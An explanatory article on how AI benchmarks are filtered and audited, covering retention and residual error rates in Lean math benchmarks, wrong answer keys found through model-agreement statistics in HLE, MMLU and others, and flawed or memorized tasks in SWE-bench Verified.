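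Reviewing a sample of items gives an estimate of the error rate but corrects only the items in the sample. When experts reject 28% of the items that reach them, as they did for FormalMATH, every item needs review. Once the error rate is low, reviewers can confirm it with a random sample and spend their remaining time on the riskiest items, such as those that needed many translation attempts. Results from the random sample and the riskiest items should be kept separate, since errors are more common among the latter.

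An approval also applies only to the version the expert read. Che and colleagues describe a change in Mathlib that kept the text of one definition but changed the term that Lean builds from it. The statements of 26 theorems used that definition, and an ordinary comparison of the old and new files showed no change to any of them. The two versions of the definition are provably equal in this case, but a similar change could alter what the theorems claim. Che and colleagues' tool therefore stores a fingerprint of each approved statement and the definitions behind it, and flags the statement for a new review if any of these change.

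## How many problems survive each stage, and how many errors remain

Benchmark makers usually report how many candidate problems each check removed, but heavy losses do not necessarily mean the filtering was careful. Two percentages describe how many problems survive. Stage retention is the share of candidates entering a gate (a single pass-or-fail check) that pass it. Cumulative retention is the share of the original candidates left after that gate.

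Yu and colleagues built FormalMATH from about 25,600 problems in seven collections. Of these, 92.4% remained after compilation, probably 31.7% after the model judges, 30.1% after attempted disproof, and 21.7%, or 5,560 items, after expert review. They print 32.7% for the share left after the model judges, but this is probably a misprint. They report that the judges removed 60.7 percentage points, which leaves 31.7%, and that attempted disproof removed another 1.6, which leaves the 30.1% they report.

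The disproof test removed 5% of the statements that entered it. That was only 1.6% of the original candidates, because earlier stages had already removed two-thirds of them.

Yu and colleagues' pipeline kept 30.1% of candidate statements before manual verification. Experts then passed 72.09% of those, leaving 21.7% of the original candidates. The paper's abstract mistakenly credits the pipeline with "retaining 72.09% of statements before manual verification".

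### Five pipelines side by side

Other benchmarks also lose candidate problems at successive stages of filtering. Liu and colleagues built MathlibLemma from model-generated lemmas instead of existing problems. GPT-5.1 read 109 Mathlib files and wrote 9,148 lemmas directly in Lean that seemed to be missing from the library. It then judged whether each lemma was mathematically correct, ignoring Lean syntax, and spent up to ten rounds repairing those that did not compile. Finally, Liu and colleagues removed the 289 lemmas that a standard tactic proved immediately.

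*MSC-180* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from textbook propositions in 60 branches of mathematics. One model wrote 20 Lean translations of each proposition, and another judged, yes or no, whether each translation that compiled was equivalent to its source.

| Starting candidates | Gate | Remaining | Stage retention | Cumulative retention |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FormalMATH: about 25,600 problems | Compilation | about 23,600 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
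| | Model judges | about 8,100 | 34.3% | 31.7% |
| | Attempted disproof | about 7,700 | 95.0% | 30.1% |
| | Experts | 5,560 | 72.1% | 21.7% |
| MathlibLemma: 9,148 generated lemmas | Model judge | 6,150 | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| | Compilation, after repair | 4,317 | 70.2% | 47.2% |
| | Triviality test | 4,028 | 93.3% | 44.0% |
| MSC-180: 16,949 translations | Compilation | 13,845 | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| | Model judge | 6,071 | 43.8% | 35.8% |
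| CAM-Bench: 1,550 exercises | Source review, after repair | 841 | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| | Lean translation and review | 778 | 92.5% | 50.2% |
| TCSAlgBench: 398 theorems | Compilation and model judges, up to five rounds | 221 | 55.5% | 55.5% |

Li and colleagues chose the 180 items in MSC-180 by hand, taking three propositions from each branch to cover the subject evenly, so 180 out of 6,071 is not a pass rate.

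The last column can't be used to rank the pipelines, partly because they count different things. The MSC-180 row counts translations, and there were 16,949 of them for roughly 850 propositions. If each of a proposition's 20 translations had an independent 36% chance of surviving, almost every proposition would have at least one survivor, so cumulative retention could be 36% for translations and nearly 100% for propositions. Yu and colleagues also sampled several translations per problem, but their final 21.7% is a share of problems.

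Repair doubled the number of CAM-Bench exercises that passed source review. FormalMATH's pipeline instead discarded statements that failed, although a problem could still remain if another translation of it passed.

The starting candidates also differ in quality. TCSAlgBench's 398 theorems had already gone through selection and a long series of edits before Yang and colleagues translated them into Lean, whereas CAM-Bench's 1,550 exercises came almost directly from textbooks. A pipeline that does much of its cleaning before the count begins will have a higher retention rate.

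### Calculating the residual error rate

The residual error rate is the share of flawed items among those that passed every gate. It depends on three quantities. Let g be the share of candidates that are good before filtering, s the share of good candidates that pass, and b the share of flawed candidates that pass. As shares of all the original candidates, the good ones that pass come to gs and the flawed ones that pass come to (1 − g)b. Cumulative retention is the sum of these, so the residual error rate is

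(1 − g)b / [gs + (1 − g)b].

With g = 0.4, s = 0.7 and b = 0.05, a pipeline that starts with 1,000 candidates passes 280 of the 400 good ones and 30 of the 600 flawed ones. It keeps 310 candidates, or 31%, and discards 120 good ones. Although it catches 95% of the flawed candidates, 9.7% of those it keeps are flawed, because it started with more flawed candidates than good ones.

The calculation is simpler with odds. Before filtering, the odds that a candidate is flawed are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. Filtering multiplies these odds by b/s, which is 1/14 here, and gives 30 to 280. Because filtering affects the residual error rate only through b/s, a stricter pipeline is not necessarily better. If it passed half as many good candidates and half as many flawed ones, retention would fall to 15.5% and the residual error rate would stay at 9.7%.

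Pipelines with the same retention can therefore produce benchmarks of very different quality. These four all start with 40% good candidates:

| Good candidates that pass (s) | Flawed candidates that pass (b) | Retention | Residual error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 77.5% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 70% | 5% | 31% | 9.7% |
| 55% | 15% | 31% | 29.0% |
| 31% | 31% | 31% | 60.0% |

The pipeline in the last row discards candidates at random.

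The automated gates kept similar shares of the candidates in FormalMATH (30.1%) and MSC-180 (35.8%). FormalMATH's experts rejected 28% of what they received, whereas Li and colleagues found that over 90% of the machine-written code for MSC-180 was semantically incomplete, and they rewrote all 180 items. They call an item complete if it states every premise, states the conclusion precisely and compiles on its own.

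The 90% may refer to all the translations or only to those that passed the gates. If it refers to all of them, which is the reading more favorable to the gates, at most 1,695 of the 16,949 translations were complete. Even if all of these passed, at least 4,376 of the 6,071 translations that passed, or 72%, were incomplete. The two teams applied different standards, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 28% and at least 72%.

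### Estimating the error rate from audits

Estimating s and b requires auditing rejected candidates as well as accepted ones. Zhang and colleagues had people check both for their translation agent. Scaled up to all 198 statements that compiled, the results imply that the two-judge rule accepted 131 statements, about 125 good and 6 flawed. It rejected the other 67, about 13 good and 54 flawed. So g is about 0.70, s about 0.91 and b about 0.09, and the residual error rate is about 4%.

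This 4% depends on the translator as well as the rule. If only 30% of the compiling translations had been good, a rule with the same s and b would have left about 19% flawed. Benchmark makers who reuse a published judge on harder material therefore cannot assume its published error rate still applies, and s and b would probably get worse as well.

The human labels behind such estimates also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues report that checks in Lean exposed at least three unfaithful translations that a majority of their reviewers had accepted. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a numerical check that flagged 41 statements labeled correct in the same dataset. Expert review found real defects in all 41, counting defects in the source as well as mistranslations. On a second dataset, 8 of 12 flags were real, and the other 4 came from mistakes in adapting the checker. If reviewers overlook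 flaws in accepted items, the true residual error rate is higher than the estimate.

Liu and colleagues also audited both the lemmas their judge accepted and those it rejected. Of the 53 rejected lemmas they examined, 54% were false and 46% were true. If the same proportions hold for all 2,998 rejections, the judge rejected about 1,400 true lemmas. Because the sample is so small, the number could plausibly be from 1,000 to 1,750.

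To check the remaining lemmas, they first ran seven models as provers, which together proved 1,506 of the 4,028. They then asked experts to prove 138 of the unproved lemmas, with at most two from any Mathlib file. The experts could use all of Mathlib, search tools and AI help.

| Domain | Candidates kept | Proved by models | Audited lemmas proved by experts | Estimated share without a proof |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
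| Foundational | 1,809 of 3,427 (52.8%) | 47.5% | 30 of 38 | 11% |
| Applied | 1,139 of 2,591 (44.0%) | 27.5% | 40 of 56 | 21% |
| Abstract | 1,080 of 3,130 (34.5%) | 30.9% | 37 of 44 | 11% |
| Total | 4,028 of 9,148 (44.0%) | 37.4% | 107 of 138 | 14% |

The last column multiplies the share of lemmas that the models failed to prove by the share of audited lemmas that the experts failed to prove. Liu and colleagues report this as a solvable share of about 86%. Because the audit is small, the remaining 14% could be anywhere from 10% to 19%. Again, retention is a poor guide to quality. The pipeline kept 53% of the foundational candidates and 35% of the abstract ones, but the estimated error rate is the same for both. The domain samples are too small to show whether applied mathematics really has a higher error rate.

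Two other checks suggest a lower rate. The experts proved 79 of a separate set of 94 unproved lemmas from five files, which would put the overall rate at about 10%. In a pilot covering easy and hard lemmas, reviewers judged 117 of 123 compiling lemmas provable, which would put it at 5%.

Of the 31 lemmas that the experts could not prove, 25 lacked an assumption, such as that a set is nonempty or that a function is integrable. Another 5 were false for other reasons, and 1 was probably true but needed a long development first. In the pilot, Liu and colleagues told the model to list every necessary assumption before writing each lemma. This barely helped, leaving 6 of 123 lemmas unresolved compared with 7 under the old prompt.

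The pattern is similar in FormalMATH, where Yu and colleagues classify 83.3% of their pipeline's errors as condition errors, meaning missing, altered or added assumptions. A missing assumption doesn't normally stop a statement from compiling, so b is close to 1 for these flaws at the compiler gate.

The two audits of MathlibLemma also give a rough measure of its judge's accuracy. If 14% of the 6,150 lemmas the judge accepted were flawed, the same rate as in the finished benchmark, then it passed about 79% of the good candidates and 35% of the flawed ones. This would have reduced the share of flawed lemmas from about 27% to 14%. One reason for this modest performance may be that GPT-5.1 was judging its own lemmas. If it left out a necessary assumption when writing a lemma, it may also have missed the omission when judging it.

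The 14% covers only lemmas that nobody could prove. A lemma with contradictory assumptions would count as proved, because Liu and colleagues check the proofs for placeholders and added axioms but don't check whether the assumptions can all be true together. They also acknowledge that some lemmas may restate facts already in Mathlib. They submitted six lemmas to Mathlib, and its maintainers accepted three and rejected one because it restated an existing fact.

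FormalMATH has no comparable audit of its finished items, but its retention figures allow an estimate of how many are flawed. Suppose that every statement the experts rejected was flawed. If they missed one flawed statement in ten, about 4.3% of the released items (240) are flawed. If they missed one in five, the rate is 9.7% (540 items). Static checkers later found counterexamples affecting about 1% of the items, so the true rate is probably at least that high.

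### What filtering does to coverage

Even a pipeline that removed every flawed item could distort a benchmark by removing more problems on some topics than on others. FormalMATH's seven sources fared very differently:

| Source | Level | Problems | Kept | Retention |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME | School competition | 934 | 371 | 39.7% |
| BlueMO | School competition | 3,024 | 1,099 | 36.3% |
| Omni-MATH | School competition | about 4,430 | 1,210 | 27.3% |
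| Numina-Olympiad | School competition | about 11,800 | 2,409 | 20.4% |
| U-Math | Undergraduate | 1,100 | 358 | 32.5% |
| HARDMath | Undergraduate | 1,466 | 67 | 4.6% |
| DEMIMATH | Undergraduate | 2,830 | 46 | 1.6% |

Overall, the pipeline kept 25% of the school problems and 9% of the undergraduate ones, so the undergraduate share fell from 21% of the candidates to 8.5% of the benchmark. More than nine in ten FormalMATH problems come from school competitions, although Yu and colleagues accurately describe the benchmark as ranging from olympiad problems to undergraduate theorems.

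This shift changes scores even if every remaining item is sound. A prover that solves 20% of the school problems and 5% of the undergraduate ones would score 16.8% on the original mixture and 18.7% on the filtered one.

The model judging stage removed most of the HARDMath problems, as the judges were unanimous on only 4.63% of them. If that percentage refers to all 1,466 HARDMath problems, about 68 passed this stage, and 67 are in the release. Disproof and expert review would then have removed almost none of them, although across all sources these two stages removed nearly a third of the problems that reached them.

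One explanation is that the few surviving HARDMath translations were unusually good. Another is that the olympiad-trained experts found errors in applied mathematics harder to spot. The second has some support. HARDMath lost over 95% of its problems, but the 67 that survived still include a flawed one, the weakened item about approximating an integral.

MathlibLemma's coverage shifted in a similar way, because every filter, including the triviality test, removed a larger share of the abstract lemmas than of the foundational ones. The judge accepted 71% of the foundational lemmas and 63% of the abstract ones. Of the accepted lemmas, 77% of the foundational ones and 61% of the abstract ones compiled after repair. Abstract mathematics fell from 34% of the candidates to 27% of the benchmark.

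The TCSAlgBench pipeline removed the largest share of theorems in differential privacy, the study of how to release statistics without exposing individuals. It kept 11 of 33 privacy theorems, compared with 17 of 30 on algorithmic fairness, 25 of 52 on optimization and about 60% of those on learning theory. The gap between privacy and fairness alone could be chance, but a gap as large as the one between privacy and all the other topics combined (33% against 58%) would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. Yang and colleagues caution that these rates describe how the set was made and are not expert-validated measures of accuracy.

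Privacy is also the topic on which models do worst when they write proofs in ordinary language. The best configuration Yang and colleagues compared produced accepted proofs for 94 of the 398 theorems in five runs, but for only 2 of the 33 on privacy. The Lean version therefore has proportionally fewer theorems from the hardest topic. This has little effect on the average. If that configuration's success rate on each topic stayed the same, its overall score would rise from 23.6% to 24.3% on the retained mix of topics. The loss matters more for measuring progress on privacy, because with 11 items a single proof moves the score by 9 percentage points.

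A fixed quota prevents this kind of drift. MSC-180 has exactly three items from each of its 60 branches, regardless of how many items the automated gates rejected in each branch. Meeting the quota required rewriting every item by hand, and three items are too few to measure performance in any one branch.

None of the agents that Yang and colleagues tested proved any of TCSAlgBench's 221 Lean statements. The theorems come from published papers, so a faithful Lean version should normally be provable. The agents may have failed because Lean's libraries lack much of the necessary theory, or because many of the statements are false as written. Vacuous or badly weakened statements are a less likely explanation, because they often have short proofs and the agents would probably have found some of them. To separate hard statements from unprovable ones, experts would have to try to prove a sample,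 as they did for MathlibLemma.

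## Filtering by difficulty, and finding bad items from model answers

Many benchmark makers keep only the problems that current models fail, because a problem that every model solves doesn't help compare them. This filter also favors flawed problems, because when the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the problem stays in.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items (5%) have wrong answer keys, and a model solves 80% of the valid ones. The model fails 190 of the 950 valid items. It also fails all 50 flawed items, assuming its answers never match the wrong keys. Keeping only the 240 items the model fails raises the flawed share from 5% to 21%.

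The effect grows as models improve, because they fail fewer valid items but still fail the flawed ones:

| Valid items the model solves | Flawed share of failures, starting from 1% | Flawed share of failures, starting from 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 21% |
| 95% | 17% | 51% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% |

Keeping only the items that several models all fail is like filtering with one stronger model, since a valid item is dropped as soon as any of them solves it. In a Lean benchmark, this filter removes many weakened and vacuous items, because provers solve them quickly, but it keeps every unprovable one.

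*From Small to Large* (2026) provides direct evidence of this concentration. Twelve models answered medical multiple-choice questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 then audited 612 of the answer keys without seeing the models' answers. A flag stood only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, also rejected it.

| Questions | Audited | Flags upheld |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 |
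| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 (61%) |

Only 19 of the 65 flagged questions in the last row had a wrong or outdated answer key. The other 46 were ambiguous or had a second, equally defensible answer. The audit relied on models, which may make the same mistakes as the models under test, so 61% could be too high. But shared mistakes would have to be very common to explain the whole difference between 0% and 61%.

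### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark built this way is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Contributors submitted questions, and only those that leading models failed went on to expert review (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed (19%), and 2,500 of those (19%) are in the benchmark. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

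If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had contained flawed questions, and the models had failed all of them, 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions (27%) would have been flawed. This estimate is rough because a contributor could make several attempts at writing one question. Still, it suggests that HLE could have a high error rate even if its contributors were careful.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points) conflicted with published literature. FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the benchmark and released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

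Phan and colleagues then estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of HLE's answers overall, and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer per question, the 18% rose to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many reviewers had to agree. Phan and colleagues also started HLE-Rolling, a version they update as people report errors.

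If the final expert review had removed good and bad questions at the same rate, flaws in only 2.9% of the original attempts would be enough to produce a 15.4% error rate. The reviewers presumably removed bad questions at a higher rate, so the true starting rate was probably higher than 2.9%. Very hard questions are also harder to write and check correctly, so difficulty filtering is not the only possible cause of the errors.

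In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first stage, outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the reference solution separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and internal experts weighed the evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two expert teams independently repaired questions that had a clear fault, models proposed further repairs, and internal experts chose the final version. This added 1,143 repaired questions to the 668. The remaining 689 are labeled "uncertain", with a note on the kind of specialist who could settle them.

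Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the reference solution, which does not affect scores, so these counts do not mean that 73% of HLE is flawed. The models' results on the text-only questions give a better estimate. For five of the seven models in the results table, the overall gain in accuracy was 26% of the gain on questions whose problem or answer had changed. For the other two it was 24% and 29%. Only changed questions could produce a gain, so they must make up about 26% of the text-only set. Some of these changes only fixed notation, but some of the uncertain questions are probably flawed too.

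The repaired questions also turned out to be easier than the rest. The last column below is an estimate that uses the 26% share:

| Model | Changed questions, original version | Changed questions, after repair | All other questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
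| Qwen3 Max | 14.2% | 48.5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 33% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

We would expect this result from difficulty filtering, because a question with a wrong answer key can pass the filter without being hard. Once someone corrects the key, the question looks easier than the others. But Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they verified and repaired questions, which may have biased some corrected keys toward the answers models give.

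The right correction can be debatable, as with a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes the next words of a text and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks what share of the proposals the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors run the two models' calculations differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. Someone running the test on real hardware could still get the original answer, so the question was arguably ambiguous rather than simply wrong.

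### Items that strong models miss and weak ones pass

Every model may fail an item that is merely hard, so failure alone is weak evidence of a flaw. Which models fail is more informative. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should succeed more often than models that do badly. A wrong answer key can reverse this, because strong models are marked wrong for giving the correct answer, while weak models sometimes match the key by accident.

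*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures this with item discrimination, the correlation between models' results on one item and their total scores on all the others. Here is a made-up example with five models, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure:

| Score on other items | Sound item | Wrongly keyed item | Item that every model fails |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
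| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Discrimination** | **0.87** | **−0.58** | **undefined** |

The last item has no discrimination because every model has the same result, so this test cannot distinguish an impossible item from a very hard one. This is a serious limitation for Lean benchmarks, where no prover can prove a false statement. In MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the paper finds one question with a discrimination of 0.84 and two others near or below zero.

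Truong and colleagues developed this idea into an audit method. They start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, then the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item of difficulty z must have the form

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

This is the Rasch model, a standard tool for analyzing exams. Under it, greater ability raises the chance of passing every item, so no two items should have a negative correlation. Truong and colleagues flag items that break this rule, using three statistics:

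- **Average tetrachoric correlation.** For each pair of items, this assumes that a pass means some hidden, normally distributed quantity exceeded a threshold. It estimates the correlation between the two hidden quantities from how many models passed both items, only one, or neither. The method then averages an item's correlations with all the others.
- **Scalability coefficient.** This adds up an item's covariances with all the other items and compares the total with what chance variation would produce.
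- **Item-total correlation.** This is the correlation between results on the item and total scores. It is almost the same as item discrimination, except that the total includes the item itself.

On 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which an earlier audit had labeled invalid, all three statistics found invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models. But each statistic found many invalid questions early in its ranking and few after that, and the three missed different ones.

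Experts then read the most suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the project, 42 of the top 50 (84%) were invalid in the benchmark where this share was highest. This figure doesn't measure how many flaws remain further down the list.

One of the nine was ThaiExam, which a native Thai speaker reviewed. Some questions had no single correct answer because they depended on cultural norms. Others had scanning errors, such as the Thai numeral ๗ (seven) appearing as ๓ (three), which made the answer key wrong.

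A model can also do a first review if given the question, the answer key and several responses. OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, of which people judged 30 invalid. Of these, 28 had grading faults, such as rejecting a correct price because of its decimal places. The Stanford account gives o1's precision as 98%, which may mean that o1 classified 98 of the 100 questions correctly. It cannot be precision in the usual sense, because with only 30 invalid questions, precision would be 100% with no false positives and at most 97% with one or more.

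The Rasch model also assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. Truong and colleagues show that if a benchmark measures several, a valid item can correlate negatively with other items. Suppose a mathematics benchmark includes a few questions on Thai culture, and the models that know most about Thailand are weak at mathematics. The Thai questions would look suspicious even if their answer keys were right, so a flag is only a reason for an expert to read the item.

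### Fitting a curve to each item

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more flexible model of how success depends on ability. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses to a request is best, and three are multiple-choice tests in mathematics or science. For each item, the chance that a model with ability θ matches the key is

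c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The number b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply success changes with ability. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, which is about 1/4 for a sound four-choice question. A very strong model matches it with probability d, which should be close to 1 if the key is right and close to 0 if it is wrong, because the strongest models then choose a different answer.

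Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability, mainly from items that fit the overall ranking of models. They then fit each item's curve twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and compare how well the two curves fit the answers. If the curve with d = 0 fits better, the item is suspicious, and the size of the difference determines its place in the list.

This flagged 874 items. Among the top 200, excluding items where both answers were acceptable, 95% had a wrong key. A much simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models give an answer that differs from the key, reached 91.5%. Most of the signal therefore comes from strong models' answers differing from the key, and fitting the curves adds a little more.

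GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 114 models, made the judgments behind these percentages after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. Removing it from the panel barely changed the ranking, but this does not rule out mistakes it shares with the other models. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-ranked items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a key when either answer was acceptable.

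Precision falls when fewer models are available:

| Models in the panel | Wrong keys among the top 100 |
|---:|---:|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

The method also misses a little under half of the flawed items. Across all 874 flagged items, 81% (about 710) had a wrong answer key or no single best answer. The rate was only 3% among unflagged items, but there were about 18,300 of them, so roughly 550 flawed items went unflagged.

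Some of the errors came from older benchmarks. One problem describes a hawk dropping its prey, which falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45, and asks for the length of the prey's path. The correct answer is 209.1 meters. When MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, turned this into a question with ten choices, the answer key became 198.7 meters. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can recognize the better of two responses, inherited that key. Its two responses to this question give 198.7 and 202.7 meters, so neither is correct.

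A sound but difficult question can look like one with a wrong answer key. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, each of which two independent experts had to answer correctly. Land and Bikel assumed that its keys were right, but the method flagged 6 of the 165 questions they tested. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. The models' answers alone are not enough to tell such a question from one with a wrong key, and some of the six keys may be wrong.

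### When every model disagrees with the key

Land and Bikel first removed the items on which all models gave the same answer, because the curves cannot be fitted usefully to them. In 27 of these items, every general-purpose model had rejected the key. They read these 27 by hand and judged that 22 had wrong keys and the other 5 were matters of taste. Most were choices between two responses, and a hundred models are unlikely to all get a sound item of that kind wrong.

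Unanimous failure was weaker evidence of a flawed question on older, harder tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models missed, and most of the answer keys were correct. Checking which wrong answer the models chose helped find the flawed ones. In seven of the questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and six of these seven had a wrong key or several correct choices.

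Reviewers can find bad questions in a small exam without statistical methods, by rereading the ones that models rarely answer correctly. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers reread every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in one high-school exam. The other questions they reread were difficult, or depended on images or on earlier questions.

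A December 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied the unanimity test to MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Yue and Vance gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance settled 63 of these cases and found the key wrong in all of them. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct choice, and experts preferred a third answer for the other.

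One of the wrong keys was for a question about the purchase of an entertainment system made in China. The keyed answer was that both US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) would fall. All twelve models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. The models were right. GDP counts only what a country produces, so the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

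Unanimity was very precise but missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected 85 of the keys, and all twelve models agreed on an answer other than the keyed one for only 34 of them.

As with two human reviewers, the overlap between the two audits gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. The estimate is 63 × 85 / 34 ≈ 158, or 2.9% of the questions, and is probably too low. Together the audits found 114, which leaves about 44 undiscovered.

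### Mistakes that models share

All these methods assume that strong models are usually right when they agree with each other but not with the key. But models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. Wrong keys explain some of this agreement, but shared misconceptions would produce it too. On 134 questions, all the usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. These questions are candidates for review, because the agreement alone doesn't confirm an error.

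*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question agreed, they were wrong 13–22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% of the time on a harder one, MedXpertQA. The paper counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the key, so some of these cases may be errors in the key. When the researchers supplied documents that contradicted the agreed answer, the models abandoned 14–27% of their wrong answers and only 3–6% of their right ones. Simply instructing a model to argue the opposite changed none of the 746 answers the researchers tested.

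Some models may also repeat a wrong key from memory, because benchmark questions and answers often end up in training data. Even a little memorization weakens a unanimity test. If each of twelve models has an independent 5% chance of repeating a wrong key, all twelve give a different answer only 54% of the time.

Land and Bikel found one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, that may have learned wrong keys. Reward models score other models' responses so that developers can train on the better ones. On the response-comparison benchmarks, its choices matched 78% of the flagged keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmark data or tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not determine which, because the model's training data is not public.

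If every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, whether through memorization or a shared misconception, the item looks like an easy one that they all solved, so no analysis of passes and failures can find it. The same is true of Lean items with weakened statements that every prover passes.

Deleting flagged items without reading them would also inflate the scores of the models that helped flag them. Suppose two equally good models each solve 70 of 100 valid items, and their failures are independent. If someone deletes the 30 items that the first model fails, the first model scores 100% on the remaining 70, while the second still scores about 70%. Using a large panel of models reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.4 did not fault the keys of 166 of Land and Bikel's 874 flagged items (about 19%). Strong models tend to fail these items, so deleting them would raise strong models'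 scores for no good reason.

Reviewing each item before deleting it reduces this bias, especially if the reviewer cannot see the models' answers. In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 questions with upheld flags raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two models were no longer tied. But the audit drew 552 of its 612 questions from those the models had missed or disagreed on, so it was much more likely to find wrong answer keys that lowered scores than ones that raised them. Finding keys that raise scores requires reading a sample of the items that models pass, including the models' proofs if the benchmark is in Lean.

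## Auditing and correcting a benchmark after release

Some flaws get through careful screening and only become visible once models have attempted the problems. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023. Each task is based on a reported problem (an issue) in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code change that fixed it (a pull request). The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the new code solves the problem and that everything else still works.

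Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to show what behavior the tests checked. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three working independently on each. It released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

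By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

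In 49 tasks, the tests required code details that the issue did not mention. One issue was a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A correct fix that uses any other name fails with an import error.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one issue reported that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic missed the solution zero. The developer's pull request also fixed two other issues, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the problem they were given but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

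The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% would leave little room for improvement. The true share of flawed tasks is probably higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and most tests that accept wrong solutions would be among those.

Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added around Django 4.1, so it had evidently learned about the real fix in training.

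OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, wrote out the solution's exact change to a rule for valid usernames.

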